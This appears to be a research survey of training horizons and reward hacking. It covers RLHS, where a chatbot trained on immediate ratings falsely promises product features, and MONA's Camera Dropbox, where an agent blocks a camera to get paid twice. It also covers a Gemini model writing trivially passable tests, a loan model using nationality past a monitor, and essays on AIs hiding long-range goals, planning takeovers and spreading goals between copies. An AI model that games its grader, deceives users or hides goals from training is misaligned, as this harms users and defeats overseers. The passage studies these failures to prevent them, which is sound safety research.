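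In simulations with 200 real shows, the method did almost as well as a hypothetical system that could see all 60 days of results immediately. A system that looked only at whether people returned the next day kept making serious mistakes. When the researchers replaced the knowledge from earlier shows with an uninformative starting belief, most of the advantage disappeared and the method did about as well as waiting for the full results. Its forecasts therefore depend on new shows behaving like old ones, which is the comparability condition. Unlike a one-time forecast, these forecasts are updated as real results arrive, and by day 60 the complete record outweighs the initial forecast.

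Spotify tested the method on hundreds of millions of users over two months, against its existing long-term system. Among recently released shows, each recommendation led to over 50 percent more listening minutes in the following 60 days. Across all the shows in the row, minutes rose by over 10 percent and active days by 7 percent, with slightly fewer first listens. The test version left out the bandit's exploration of uncertain shows, so the gains come from the better forecast alone.

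Two systems from 2026 apply the same idea to more kinds of behaviour. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes how Pinterest searched for early behaviour that predicts whether users will return, then turned it into rewards for its recommender. A/B tests showed consistent improvements, and Pinterest now uses the system in its home feed, search and notifications. Netflix's *GenRec* (2026), a language model that ranks recommendations, learns more from the viewing choices that past data links to long-term satisfaction. In both cases, designers chose the early signals because they correlate with later outcomes, which does not show that they cause those outcomes. People with a lot of free time watch more this week and remain users for longer, but getting a busy person to watch more this week need not make that person stay.

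### Judging advice before and after it plays out

When people rate a chatbot's advice, their rating includes a guess about how well following it will turn out. For example, someone who has just received shopping advice has not yet used the product. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce answers that get high ratings, which gives it an incentive to raise users' expectations of a purchase instead of helping them make a better one.

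In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied a chatbot that helps people choose between three products. The chatbot can see every product feature, but the customer can't. Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution and none of the three has it. If the chatbot admits this, the customer buys nothing, for a utility of 0. If it claims one of them has 8K, the customer buys it expecting a good result and ends up with a utility of −1. A rating given straight after the conversation favours the false claim, while one given after the television arrives favours the honest answer.

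Their alternative, *reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation*, uses a language model to simulate what the customer does and what happens next, and the rater sees the result before rating the advice. The simulator does not treat the chatbot's claims about the products as evidence, so the chatbot gains nothing by making those claims more optimistic. Liang and colleagues trained one version of the chatbot on immediate ratings and another on ratings given after the simulated outcome. A larger language model supplied both sets of ratings. They tested both versions with 200 people, who rated the advice immediately and again after learning whether the product met their needs.

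| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the advice (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The chatbots' immediate ratings hardly differed, although one chatbot left people worse off on average than if they had bought nothing. Its immediate ratings did not correlate significantly with true utility. The chatbot trained with hindsight was also more truthful on tests unrelated to shopping.

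The simulator's task in this experiment was easy because the outcome depended mainly on whether a listed feature was really there. It could not have shown a rater that the television would break after three years. A chatbot could also learn to recommend whatever the simulator consistently overrates, even though it cannot influence the simulator's judgments during a conversation. Liang and colleagues expect complex situations with many stages to need simulations that adapt as events unfold. Designers can also deliberately use ratings that reflect the rater's own foresight as the reward, as in proposals to train agents on human approval.

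### When the system acts on its own forecast

An early measure that predicts a later outcome may stop predicting it once a system starts to raise the measure. One workshop participant gave Sigerson and colleagues the example of a company that finds that engagement on day 7 predicts engagement on day 60. The company could raise day-7 engagement by sending everyone a notification every seven days. People would then open the app because of the notification, whereas the visits in the old records had shown that people liked the app.

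Refitting the forecast does not necessarily help. Suppose the news app gives everyone the new ranking and refits its forecast a year later. Every reader has now seen the misleading headlines, and heavier clickers still stay longer, so the new forecast is 35 plus the number of clicks. It gives 57 percent for the new ranking, which is correct, but 55 percent for the old ranking, where the true figure is 60. The forecast therefore wrongly implies that going back would lose users. Like KataGo's, it is accurate for what the system does and wrong about the alternative.

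The app could have found the mistake by keeping a random group of readers on the old ranking for a year. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing replaces a well-run long experiment, and that companies should, where they can, learn their forecasts from past experiments instead of from correlations between users. Forecasts learned from experiments can still be wrong. If one group happens to include more active people, its early and late figures will both be higher, so even experiments on changes that do nothing can make the early measure look like a cause of the late one. Measuring the early effect in one half of each experiment's users and the late effect in the other half removes this error.

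Past experiments also cover only part of what a system might try. A forecast learned from changes to notifications can mislead when a company applies it to changes in ranking. Teams usually stop ordinary experiments early when the effects are very large, good or bad, so the long-run records contain mostly modest changes. A system that searches for the highest forecast will tend to pick changes with unusually large early effects, for which there are few long-run results to check the forecast against.

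## Camera Dropbox: short-sighted training with a far-sighted reward

If a system can raise its score by tampering with whatever measures its success, a longer horizon gives it more time to set that up. In *MONA* (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) proposed a way to remove the incentive to tamper while keeping the foresight. They train the agent as if each step were its last, but an overseer adds to each step's reward an estimate of how useful the step will be later. The overseer can be a person, another model or a formula.

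The method targets *multi-step reward hacking*, where an agent gets a high return from a plan its designer would not want, and no single step is enough to get that return. For example, an early step might weaken a test that the agent takes later. Farquhar and colleagues assume that an overseer can judge one step more reliably than a long plan, so they try to turn the multi-step problem into a single-step one.

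### The two objectives

Here r₁ is the reward for the current step, r₂ is the reward for the next step, and a₁ is the overseer's approval of the current step.

| | Ordinary training | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| The agent learns to maximize | r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … to the end of the episode | r₁ + a₁ |
| Objective horizon | set by γ and the episode length | one step |
| Source of foresight | rewards that arrive later | the overseer's estimate |

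MONA's formula resembles the target in TD learning, which adds a critic's forecast to the next reward. If the overseer's approval equalled a perfect critic's forecast, the same actions would score highest under both, and Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA then finds the best policy for the whole task. If the approval equals an expert's value function, the trained agent does at least as well as that expert.

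A critic learns from what happens after the agent acts, so if a trick keeps earning reward, the critic's forecast rises at every step that leads to it. In MONA, by contrast, the approval must not depend on the observed consequences of the agent's action. In the startup founder example, MONA would reward a step according to what an experienced investor thinks of it today, and would not change that reward based on how the sale turned out.

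Farquhar and colleagues also use a causal diagram to compare the agents' incentives. An ordinary agent can gain by influencing any later state or reward in the episode, while a MONA agent can gain only by influencing the next state and the reward and approval for its current action. The MONA agent still has a reason to make a step look better than it is, but no reason to prepare a trick that would raise its reward three steps later.

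### One box wanted, two boxes paid

Camera Dropbox is a small grid, usually four squares by four, with two boxes and a hole in one corner. The agent is supposed to push one box into the hole. It gets a reward of 1 for each box that goes in and −0.01 for each step, and an episode lasts at most 50 steps. A camera watches the hole and ends the episode when it records a box going in. If the agent first blocks the camera's view with one box, the episode continues after the other goes in, and the agent can collect the reward twice. The design follows a 2015 thought experiment by Stuart Armstrong about an agent that interferes with the sensor meant to stop it.

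Suppose the intended solution takes 8 steps and the trick takes 20. Their returns are 1 − 0.08 = 0.92 and 2 − 0.20 = 1.80, so ordinary training favours the trick.

To simulate an overseer, the researchers computed the best policy under a corrected reward, which gives 1 for the first box and −1 for any further box. They used that policy's value function as the approval. Suppose the agent can push a box toward the hole, which leaves 4 steps to get it in, or in front of the camera, which leaves 9 steps to get one box in. The approvals are 0.96 and 0.91, or 0.95 and 0.90 after the step penalty of 0.01, so the one-step agent pushes the box toward the hole. An ordinary agent that has learned it can get both boxes in within 14 steps after blocking the camera values that move at 2 − 0.15 = 1.85, so it blocks the camera.

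### How behaviour changes with the horizon

Training can also use horizons between those of MONA and ordinary training. The researchers computed exact policies, without a neural network, for optimization horizons from one step to the full 50. They sorted the results into three kinds of behaviour: failing to get a box in, pushing in one box, and blocking the camera to push in two.

In the example above, an agent with no approval and a horizon under 8 steps cannot tell a useful move from a useless one, since every plan it can evaluate earns only penalties. With a horizon of 8 to 19 steps it can find the plan for one box, and with 20 or more it can find the plan for two. In the experiment, the agent without approval likewise went from failure to the intended behaviour to reward hacking as its horizon grew. With approval, the agent could do the task at much shorter horizons. When the approval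 was exact, an agent optimizing one step ahead did what the designers wanted, and hacking became more likely as the horizon grew.

Farquhar and colleagues then added random noise to the approval, with a standard deviation of up to 0.9. Under the exact approval, a step toward the goal and a step away from it differ by only about 0.02, so even noise of 0.3 is some fifteen times larger than the difference the agent has to detect. With noisy approval, an agent optimizing one step ahead often failed, and it needed a longer horizon before the real reward for a box could guide it. Even at high noise, some horizon still gave strong performance without hacking, though very noisy approval led to more hacking than no approval at all.

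The safe range depends on how many steps the hack takes. In a version with four boxes, the researchers varied how many the agent needed to block the camera. The more boxes it needed, the longer the horizon could be before hacking appeared. In a real task, a designer wouldn't know in advance what the hack is or how many steps the shortest one takes, so the researchers recommend choosing the horizon cautiously.

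They also trained neural networks with PPO. Agents trained with ordinary PPO learned to block the camera in two of three runs, and in the third the agent didn't find this trick and earned much less reward. Agents trained with MONA learned the intended behaviour. When MONA training started from a policy that always blocked the camera, the agent unlearned the trick in about as many steps as it took to learn the task from scratch. This result is more informative because the agent already knew the trick, so poor exploration can't explain why it stopped.

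A short horizon does not guarantee safety. If a box already blocks the camera and a second box is one push from the hole, a one-step agent has an incentive to push it in. A longer horizon does not always improve performance either. In a small example from Farquhar and colleagues, an agent looking one step ahead gets a return of 91 and an agent looking two steps ahead gets −91. The reason is the same one that led the agent at γ = 0.5 to choose the branch with the 50 and the later loss.

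### Approval that depends on results

Two further experiments trained Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, on two-step tasks. In the first, the model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. An automatic grader checked whether the tests were correct but not whether they covered the problem. Ordinary training led the model to write correct tests that were trivially easy to pass, and it had a high measured score but a low score on separate, better tests. MONA had a lower measured score but did better on the separate tests. The researchers gave both methods the same feedback, so the difference came from whether the reward for the code also trained the writing of the tests. They had to instruct the model to program badly at the start because it was already too good at such problems to improve, and they think this affected what it explored.

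In the second task the model summarized a loan application and then decided on the loan from the summary alone. It was not supposed to use the applicant's nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the rewarded answer, while income and expenses predicted it 70 percent of the time. With a reward of 1 for a match and −1 otherwise, the best average score without using nationality is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. MONA reached roughly that score. Ordinary training exceeded it, so the model must have used nationality even though a monitor was checking the summaries.

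The researchers then changed the source of the approval. After the agent's first step, a frozen model finished the task, and the program used the actual result as the approval. The agent was still trained to optimize only one step ahead, but multi-step reward hacking came back.

VinePPO's continuations also credit each step based on the final result, which is what a designer wants when the final grade is reliable. When the grade has a flaw, they credit steps for exploiting it just as accurately. In the loan task, the credit covered the whole episode even though the objective extended only one step ahead.

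Farquhar and colleagues rank kinds of approval by how much they depend on results. In the most cautious kind, the overseer judges whether a step would help if the overseer had to finish the task personally. In the next, the overseer estimates how useful the step is given that the agent will carry on, without checking what the agent then does. The main experiments used this second kind, and the researchers expect it to be the right choice in many cases. A designer could also ask a stronger forecaster, such as a prediction market, but traders might notice that a hack will succeed and bid the forecast up without explaining why. Approval based on simulated outcomes is riskier still, and approval based on real outcomes turns MONA back into ordinary training. Feedback given after a simulated outcome made the shopping chatbot more honest, but Farquhar and colleagues argue against relying on it for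 superhuman systems.

### Replacing the exact overseer with a learned one

In Camera Dropbox, the approval came from a solved version of the task, which no real overseer would have. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026), an independent researcher, summarized the results that Farquhar and colleagues had released, then trained new agents with a learned approval instead. Two simple classifiers estimate the probability that the agent is on the way to the intended behaviour and the probability that it is on the way to a hack. The approval is the first probability minus the second, so a step rated 0.6 and 0.1 earns 0.5.

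| Training | Reward hacking | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, released results | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval, released results | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval, Heath's best run | 0% | 11.9% |

The zero in the last row is weak evidence of safety. In 88 percent of cases the agent did neither thing, and an agent that rarely gets one box into the hole has little chance of getting two in. The new runs were also short. Heath trained for 768 to 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and ran most settings only once. The best run lasted 1,536 steps, or about thirty full-length episodes, and an ordinary agent might not have discovered the camera trick in that time either.

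Heath acknowledges all this and leaves open whether longer training would produce competent agents or bring the hacking back. A harder problem is that the classifiers learned from examples that separate the intended behaviour from the hack, and nobody could label such examples in a task where the designers cannot recognize the hack.

### When a reward already contains a forecast

The agent's reward is approval, which is a forecast of later benefits. This is safe as long as the agent only compares its options for the current step, but it becomes a problem when training adds up these rewards over time.

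Suppose an agent is building a product. The overseer scores a finished prototype at 0.9 for its prospects and delivery at 1, and delivery ends the project. At each step the agent can deliver or keep the prototype. If it looks one step ahead, it delivers, because 1 is more than 0.9. If it looks ten steps ahead, delivering now totals 1, while keeping the prototype for nine steps and delivering on the tenth totals 9.1. If the ten-step window moves forward with the agent, delivery always stays nine steps away, so the agent never delivers. A two-step horizon is enough to make the agent wait, since keeping the prototype for one step and then delivering totals 1.9. With a discount factor γ, waiting is better whenever γ is above 0.1.

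The forecast is correct, since a prototype with a 90 percent chance of leading to a delivery is worth 0.9. The mistake is to give the agent that reward again at every step. RUDDER avoids this by rewarding *changes* in the forecast. The agent would get 0.9 once for reaching the prototype, nothing for keeping it and 0.1 for delivering it.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that even slightly confusing means with ends can cause serious misalignment. In its three-state example, the agent spends most of its time in an ordinary state with a reward of 0. Each attempt to leave succeeds with a small probability ε and takes the agent to an intermediate state with a reward of −1. From there, the agent can move to the goal, where it receives a large reward M and returns to the ordinary state, or it can stay in the intermediate state indefinitely,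 receiving −1 per step.

With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, an agent that always moves on earns about 0.97 per step on average. Suppose the designer mistakenly gives the intermediate state a reward of M/20, or 5, because it leads to the goal. By the designer's measure, an agent that stays there earns 5 per step, while one that keeps going for the goal earns about 1.03. So the agent stays, and its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible. Any mistaken reward above about 0.99, which is less than one percent of M, would have the same effect.

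The prototype and the three-state example fail in the same way, because the agent can collect the reward for a means repeatedly but the reward for the end only rarely. In the prototype example, delivery ends the project, so without discounting, any positive score for the prototype makes waiting more rewarding than delivering. In the three-state example, the agent can return to the goal, but the wait is so long that even a small error in the reward makes it prefer the intermediate state. That state is also harmful, whereas an undelivered prototype merely earns nothing. According to Marklund and colleagues, a task is vulnerable when it has both a high-reward state that the agent can't visit often and a valuable but unrewarding state that it can visit often.

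Marklund and colleagues also show how the confusion arises without anyone deciding to reward progress. A common method learns a reward function from people's choices between short pieces of behaviour, assuming that people choose by the reward within each piece. But people also consider where each piece leads. If someone picks vegetables over ice cream for their health, the learned reward function may treat the choice as a preference for the taste. They prove that when people compare single steps from the same state and weigh the future correctly, the learned reward function is the value function plus a constant. In their example, an agent trained on such a reward always gets stuck at the intermediate state if M is large enough.

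Something similar happened in a 2018 study of Atari games by Borja Ibarz and colleagues. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. The learned reward function gave reward for being near the top of the ladder, and the trained agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely.

This gives MONA a second reason to keep the horizon short, separate from the camera. If designers want to lengthen it, they can use Farquhar and colleagues' formula for intermediate horizons, which sums the real rewards within the window and adds approval once, at the end, so an agent cannot collect the same forecast repeatedly. But in their description of the gridworld experiments, approval is added to the reward before the planning over several steps, which would count it at each step. The long-horizon results with approval may therefore combine camera hacking with repeated counting of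 approval. Agents can learn to hack at long horizons without the repeated counting, since those given ordinary training without approval did so too.

### Does good approval bring the long-range aims back?

The AI researcher Richard Ngo criticized myopic training in 2020, and Farquhar and colleagues cite his critique and thank him for conversations about how myopia can fail. Ngo mainly argues that if the agent is to become competent at long tasks, the overseer has to score each step according to what it will lead to. Even when trained with a horizon of one step, an agent that learns to get high scores then has the same reason to plan ahead as an ordinary agent, because planning is how it works out which step the overseer will score highly.

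Ngo supports this with an equivalence. For any approval function there is an ordinary reward function that makes the same actions best over the long run:

reward for an action = its approval − γ × (highest approval available in the next state)

For the prototype with γ = 1, delivering earns 1, since nothing follows it, and keeping earns 0.9 − 1 = −0.1. An agent trained on these rewards over any number of steps delivers immediately, as the one-step agent did. Since a designer can convert one kind of training into the other, Ngo sees no safety benefit in the short horizon itself.

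Ngo grants that the equivalence fails if the agent can interfere with its own training, and considers manipulating the overseer the most likely way this would happen. In the example, an agent writes a bestselling novel one paragraph at a time and plans to work propaganda into it. To judge the first paragraph, the overseer has to predict the rest. If the prediction is detailed enough to tell whether the book will sell, reading it may also sway the overseer, who then approves of the first paragraph slightly more. Ngo argues that a prediction too vague to sway anyone is also too vague to train an agent for demanding work such as designing a rocket, where the overseer would have to know months ahead which bolts the rocket needs.

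Rohin Shah, later the senior author of MONA, agreed at the time that myopic training need not produce short-sighted thinking. But Shah argued that errors in approval do less harm than errors in an ordinary reward. A small error in an ordinary reward can make a disastrous plan the best one, because the agent searches for whatever plan earns the most. With approval, this is unlikely because the overseer would have to approve of each strange step along the way. Shah also expected the overseer to be more capable than the agent, perhaps with help from other AI systems. Ngo replied that an overseer who notices a strange step could penalize it under ordinary training too. They ended up disagreeing about whether an overseer can judge a step other than by estimating its consequences.

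MONA's experiments partly answer this. Given identical feedback, ordinarily trained agents learned hacks that the one-step agents did not, so the short horizon did matter for the kind of imperfect feedback that designers give. But the experiments did not compare MONA with the agent in Ngo's equivalence, an ordinary agent whose reward the designer has converted. They also did not include a long task with an overseer weaker than the agent. The gridworld's overseer had solved the task exactly, and the language-model tasks had two steps. The gridworld's noise was random, whereas a manipulated overseer would make errors that favor the agent.

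The loan experiment gives some support to Ngo's side. Looking at results is the easiest way to make approval more accurate, and it brought the hacking back. But the experiment does not show that all accurate approval would lead to hacking, since an overseer could be good at predicting which honest steps help and still give no credit for dishonest ones.

Farquhar and colleagues respond that MONA removes the incentive that training creates for multi-step hacking but can't guarantee that an agent won't hack. A model could still acquire long-range aims from other parts of its training and pursue them. Some learners trained one step at a time have also come to cooperate with their own later selves.

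### What the researchers are willing to give up

MONA agents will almost by definition earn less measured reward than ordinary ones, because ordinary training maximizes measured reward over the whole episode. In the coding and loan tasks, MONA was meant to give up that reward. But it can also miss good strategies when the overseer can't see why they are good. Experts at first took AlphaGo's Move 37 against Lee Sedol for a blunder, and Farquhar and colleagues think it would be difficult, if not impossible, for MONA to learn such a move. AlphaZero's long sacrifices in chess would face the same obstacle if the overseer judged positions by counting pieces.

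None of the three test tasks contained a good strategy that the overseer would have missed, so the experiments do not measure how much performance MONA loses when the overseer does miss one. Go also has a perfectly specified reward, which leaves nothing for MONA to protect against. Accepting that loss makes more sense when the final grade is unreliable and nobody can be sure of spotting a bad plan.

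In 2025 the researchers thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of the time and recommended trying better monitoring first. They made an exception for cases where even a few disguised failures would be unacceptable and the designers don't trust their monitor to catch them all. They warned that training an ordinary agent against a weak monitor is like treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, because the failures that survive are the ones the monitor misses.

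Step size matters as much as the number of steps. If a single step covers a week of work, an agent can fit an entire hack inside it, and a one-step horizon offers no protection. The researchers therefore advise making steps no larger than the overseer can judge accurately. For a very capable agent, that could mean very short steps that each need their own approval, though the researchers don't know how short.

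## Policies that look further ahead than their training objective

MONA assumes that training an agent one step at a time removes its incentive to prepare for later steps. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) had already tested that assumption in a very simple setting and found that it can fail. Some learners gave up reward at the current step for a larger reward at the next, although their training objective counted only the current step's reward.

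### A prisoner's dilemma against one's own last move

In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players gains by defecting, whatever the other does, but both are worse off if both defect than if both cooperate. In Krueger and colleagues' version, a single agent plays against its own previous move. At each step it cooperates or defects, and its reward depends on that choice and the one before.

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
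|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting raises the reward at the current step by half a point and lowers it at the next step by a whole point, so cooperating gives the higher discounted return whenever the discount factor γ is above 0.5. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 per step, and one that always defects averages −1/2. At γ = 0 a learner should always defect, and the researchers wanted this result because it means the learner is ignoring its effect on its own future. They had in mind systems such as news recommenders, which can raise their scores by predicting readers better or by making readers easier to predict.

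The basic agent's policy was a single number that set its probability of defecting, and the agent could not see its previous move. When trained at γ = 0 with a simple policy-gradient method, it almost never learned to cooperate.

They then added an *outer loop*, a second layer of selection on top of the ordinary training. They mainly used population-based training, which runs many learners side by side. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-scoring 20 percent with copies of the best 20 percent and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. Each learner still trained at γ = 0, but with large populations and short intervals the agents often learned to cooperate.

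This happens partly because the outer loop compares learners over more steps than their own objective covers. After several steps, a habitual cooperator scores 0 and a habitual defector scores −1/2, so the outer loop copies the cooperator. Krueger and colleagues checked this by substituting an outer loop that maximized the sum of the last T rewards, and cooperation appeared only when T was greater than 1.

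Population-based training also produced cooperation when it compared learners at every single step, so a longer horizon can't explain the result. The researchers suggest that it was picking up a correlation, since a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated last time too. Suppose five learners all cooperate and score 0. If one switches to defecting, it scores 1/2, so the outer loop replaces one of the others with a copy of it. At the next step the copy scores 1/2, but the original defector scores −1/2 because it defected on its previous move. One step later both defectors score −1/2 and the three cooperators still score 0, so from then on the outer loop replaces defectors with cooperators.

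### Cooperating without an outer loop

Plain Q-learning can be misled by the same correlation. At γ = 0, a Q-learner keeps a running average of the reward each action has earned and usually takes the action with the higher average. If half of its moves came after cooperating, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −1/2, so it would defect. But an agent that mostly cooperates usually earns the 0 for cooperating twice in a row. Whenever the average for defecting rises above the average for cooperating, the agent switches to defecting, earning 1/2 once and then −1/2 repeatedly, until the average for defecting drops and it switches back.

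In 10 of 30 runs the Q-learner settled into cooperating most of the time, with both averages near −0.07. Those averages imply that about 86 percent of its moves were cooperative, which fits the 80 to 90 percent the researchers observed in several runs. The pattern remained after 50,000 steps.

However, the researchers gave each agent one invented memory of a bad result from defecting and set its previous move to cooperation. Without this setup, Q-learners always learned to defect. The result shows that γ = 0 doesn't guarantee short-sighted behaviour, but it is little evidence of how often agents trained this way look further ahead in practice.

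These cooperators did not anticipate anything either, because a policy that consists of one number cannot hold a prediction of the next step. The selection process or a biased average favoured a habit that happened to be rewarded later. Anyone who measured the policy's behavioural horizon by what it gave up would wrongly conclude that it valued the future.

### Moving learners between environments

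Krueger and colleagues' remedy, *context swapping*, runs as many copies of the environment as there are learners and moves each learner to a different copy at every step. The benefit of cooperating then goes to whichever learner arrives next, so cooperating no longer improves a learner's score relative to the others. Cooperation fell to near the baseline in most settings, but it still reached as much as 20 percent when ten learners were compared at every step. With context swapping, there were also no longer any Q-learners that cooperated most of the time.

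The remedy did not work in their simulated news recommender, where showing readers an article raised their interest in its topic and readers who liked what they saw came back more often. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also changed readers' interests faster and further and sped up the change in who was reading. After a few hundred steps, typically only one type of reader was left. Swapping did not noticeably slow these changes. The researchers think swapping suits this kind of task badly because each copy of the audience drifts in its own direction, so the best recommendations for one are wrong for another.

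*Non-myopia stories*, an essay collecting arguments about how short-sighted training could produce far-sighted agents, points out that engineers also act as an outer loop when they tune a training process and keep the versions that perform best. Engineers choose among far fewer candidates than an automatic search does, and the essay leaves open whether their selection is strong enough to matter.

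### Trained on short trips and tested on long ones

Agents can also be good at longer tasks than they practised. Myers, Ji and Eysenbach (2025) studied this in *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* for agents that take a goal as an input. A policy has *horizon generalization* if acting optimally for every goal closer than some distance c implies acting optimally for every goal, however far away. Distance is measured in time, and the distance from one state to another can differ from the distance back.

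A policy can look further ahead than its training objective if it has *planning invariance*, meaning that it takes the same action when aiming for a distant goal as when aiming for a waypoint on the best route there. Suppose such a policy is optimal for goals up to c away. For a goal up to 2c away, there is a waypoint about halfway that lies within c. The policy acts as if it were heading for the waypoint, and that action is optimal, so the policy is also optimal up to 2c. Repeating the argument extends this to 4c, 8c and so on. Myers and colleagues prove that policies based on a quasimetric, a distance that never makes a direct route longer than a detour, have this property. They also construct policies without planning invariance that are optimal up to some horizon H and fail at H + 1.

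The argument holds only if the agent succeeds at short trips everywhere. An agent that can advance one state from any point in a combination lock can open a lock of any length, but planning invariance doesn't help an agent with states it has never reached.

Real policies lose something at each doubling, so the researchers define a number η (eta), the fraction of the success rate that survives when the goal is twice as far away. If η stays constant, it determines how quickly success falls:

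| Distance, relative to goals the agent always reaches | Success at η = 0.5 | Success at η = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 50% | 80% |
| 8 times | 12.5% | 51% |
| 64 times | 1.6% | 26% |
| 1,024 times | 0.1% | 11% |

Myers and colleagues treat η = 0.5 as a critical value because the sum of the success rates over all distances is infinite when η is 0.5 or above. That sum can be infinite even if the agent almost never reaches any particular very distant goal, so the table gives a more practical picture.

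In a simple navigation task with agents trained on short trips, a contrastive method with a quasimetric network had an η of about 0.8. Methods that measured distance as a straight line between learned representations had an η near 0.5. Across the methods, those that gained least from an added planner also generalized best to distant goals, as the theory predicts. A random policy was the exception. A planner can't change its actions because they don't depend on the goal, but it also fails at nearby goals.

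They then trained a simulated four-legged robot on goals at most 10 metres away and tested it on more distant ones. Some methods kept part of their success but none generalized perfectly, and both the training algorithm and the network design made a difference. In a winding maze with the same robot, and in a task with a simulated humanoid, the quasimetric design again kept more of its success than a standard one. The critic design that generalized better also had lower one-step TD errors, although the researchers had not trained either critic to reduce them.

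Myers and colleagues leave language-model agents to future work. Their results also concern what an agent can do rather than what it wants. The tester gives the robot a distant goal, and the robot walks toward it because it was trained to walk to whatever goal it receives. An agent could be excellent at month-long projects and have no preferences about what happens after they end.

### Goals that outlast the episode

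A company that wants an AI to work for its profits ten years from now could train it on very long episodes. If each episode lasts a month and the reward comes at the end, training directly favours giving up something today for a better result in three weeks. But training still can't reward or punish the AI for caring about the next century, because no result from then can reach the training update.

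The company could instead train on short episodes and have a manager score each day's work by how much it will probably help long-term profits. The AI might learn to work only for the daily score, or it might learn to plan for the long term, as Ngo argued about approval-based training.

Long-range goals might also appear without anyone trying to produce them, but this is harder to determine. *Non-myopia stories* uses the example of an AI that collects stamps and receives its reward at the end of each day. One argument that it would develop a long-range goal is that "maximize stamps indefinitely" is simpler than "maximize stamps up until 11:59 pm today", because it doesn't specify a duration. If training tends to find simple solutions, it may find the goal without a time limit. But this argument compares two English sentences, and a shorter sentence need not correspond to a simpler network.

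The most direct argument against expecting a policy to look further ahead than its training objective is that training never rewards it for doing so. A stamp-collecting AI rewarded only for today's stamps gets nothing for tomorrow's, and training may even penalize caring about them. Suppose the AI can spend an hour building a machine that will produce stamps from tomorrow on. An AI with an open-ended goal would build the machine and have fewer stamps tonight, so training pushes it toward caring only about today.

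Much therefore depends on how often training presents such choices. If the collector never gets a chance to build the machine, both goals lead to the same behaviour and earn the same reward, so training does not favour either. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward?*, a March 2026 post, similarly argues that AIs that seek reward beyond the current episode may survive reinforcement learning if the pressure against them is weak or absent.

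The post also gives a reason why language models might start out with broader goals. Their training text often refers to an AI in the singular, by its model name. A model may therefore begin reinforcement learning with an idea of itself that includes every running copy of its weights, and seek reward for all of them. Training the model to have a consistent personality could strengthen this tendency.

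An AI with a long-range goal could also avoid the penalty by hiding the goal. In *Non-myopia stories*, the collector wants only blue stamps and passes up good chances to get others, which lowers its reward. A collector that cares only about today keeps doing this until training changes it. One that cares about blue stamps indefinitely, and understands that training would change its goal, has a reason to collect every colour now so that it can pursue blue stamps later. Caring about the distant future would then raise its reward within the episode. The argument assumes that the AI understands its training well and that training can lengthen the goal's horizon more easily than it can correct the goal.

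Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, a January 2026 essay by Alex Mallen, gives a reason to doubt that a policy will keep looking further ahead than its training objective. An AI that seeks reward only as a means to a distant goal needs extra reasoning to stop seeking reward once doing so no longer serves that goal. The AI never uses this reasoning during training, so it may fade, leaving an AI that seeks reward for its own sake.

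### How long the AI thinks its episode is

Mallen starts from an AI that wants a high reward on the current episode, a type that Joe Carlsmith and others had described, and defines an episode as the set of actions that share a reward. An episode need not match one conversation. If a model's review of its own work is rewarded separately from the work, the review belongs to a different episode, while conversations that contribute to one shared result belong to the same episode.

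A reward-seeking AI's horizon depends on its beliefs as well as its training. If it expects a reward after building one small program, it has little to gain from a plan that takes months. But if it comes to treat its whole period of use as one long episode, a plan of that length, even one to take power from its developers, might become the best way to get a high reward. Training on short tasks doesn't guarantee what the AI will assume when it receives a long one.

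Mallen also describes an AI that seeks the return on each single action. With one reward at the end and no discounting, as is usual for language models, it behaves exactly like an AI that seeks reward on the episode. The two behave differently when actions receive different returns, and Mallen suggests using MONA to deliberately produce the AI that seeks return on each action. Developers could then set MONA's approval reward to zero when the AI does real work, so that each action's return equals the final reward. The AI would perform long tasks just as well, but a takeover that needs many actions would be harder to carry out, because at each step the AI would seek only the current action's return. Mallen does not put much weight on this safeguard, because an AI that gained control of the reward could, at very little loss, also assign high reward to the earlier actions that had helped.

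Short-range goals may also be less durable than long-range ones. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (May 2026) argues that an AI aiming for its current reward has little reason to protect that aim or spread it, whereas an AI with an ambitious long-term goal has a reason to do both. Many running copies of a model may share memory files, messages and code, so one copy that acquires such a goal, by chance or because someone gave it an unusually ambitious task, might pass it on to others. If developers keep rejecting models that visibly misbehave, the remaining models may also include some patient enough to wait before misbehaving. This selection resembles the copying in Krueger and colleagues' outer loop, except that developers select for apparent good behavior as well as reward.

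These essays are analysis, and Mallen describes the later one as speculation about the future, much of which could turn out to be wrong.

### Would a reward-seeking model respond to a distant offer?

Some evidence suggests that current models think about reward. OpenAI reported in 2026 that training checkpoints of several frontier models reason explicitly about what their grader will reward. OpenAI's definition of reward-seeking covers models whether they value the grader's approval for its own sake or seek it to protect some other objective, so the finding doesn't show how far ahead these models look.

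*Fitness-Seekers* describes an experiment, the *honest test*, that could distinguish some of these. Developers give the AI full control of its own reward inside an isolated system and truthfully tell it that they may not release it if it misbehaves. An AI that wants only its current reward should set the reward to the maximum, while an AI that wants to remain in use should decline, because it would lose more later. This is the choice between 1 now and 10 later used to measure a behavioural horizon, with continued use as the 10.

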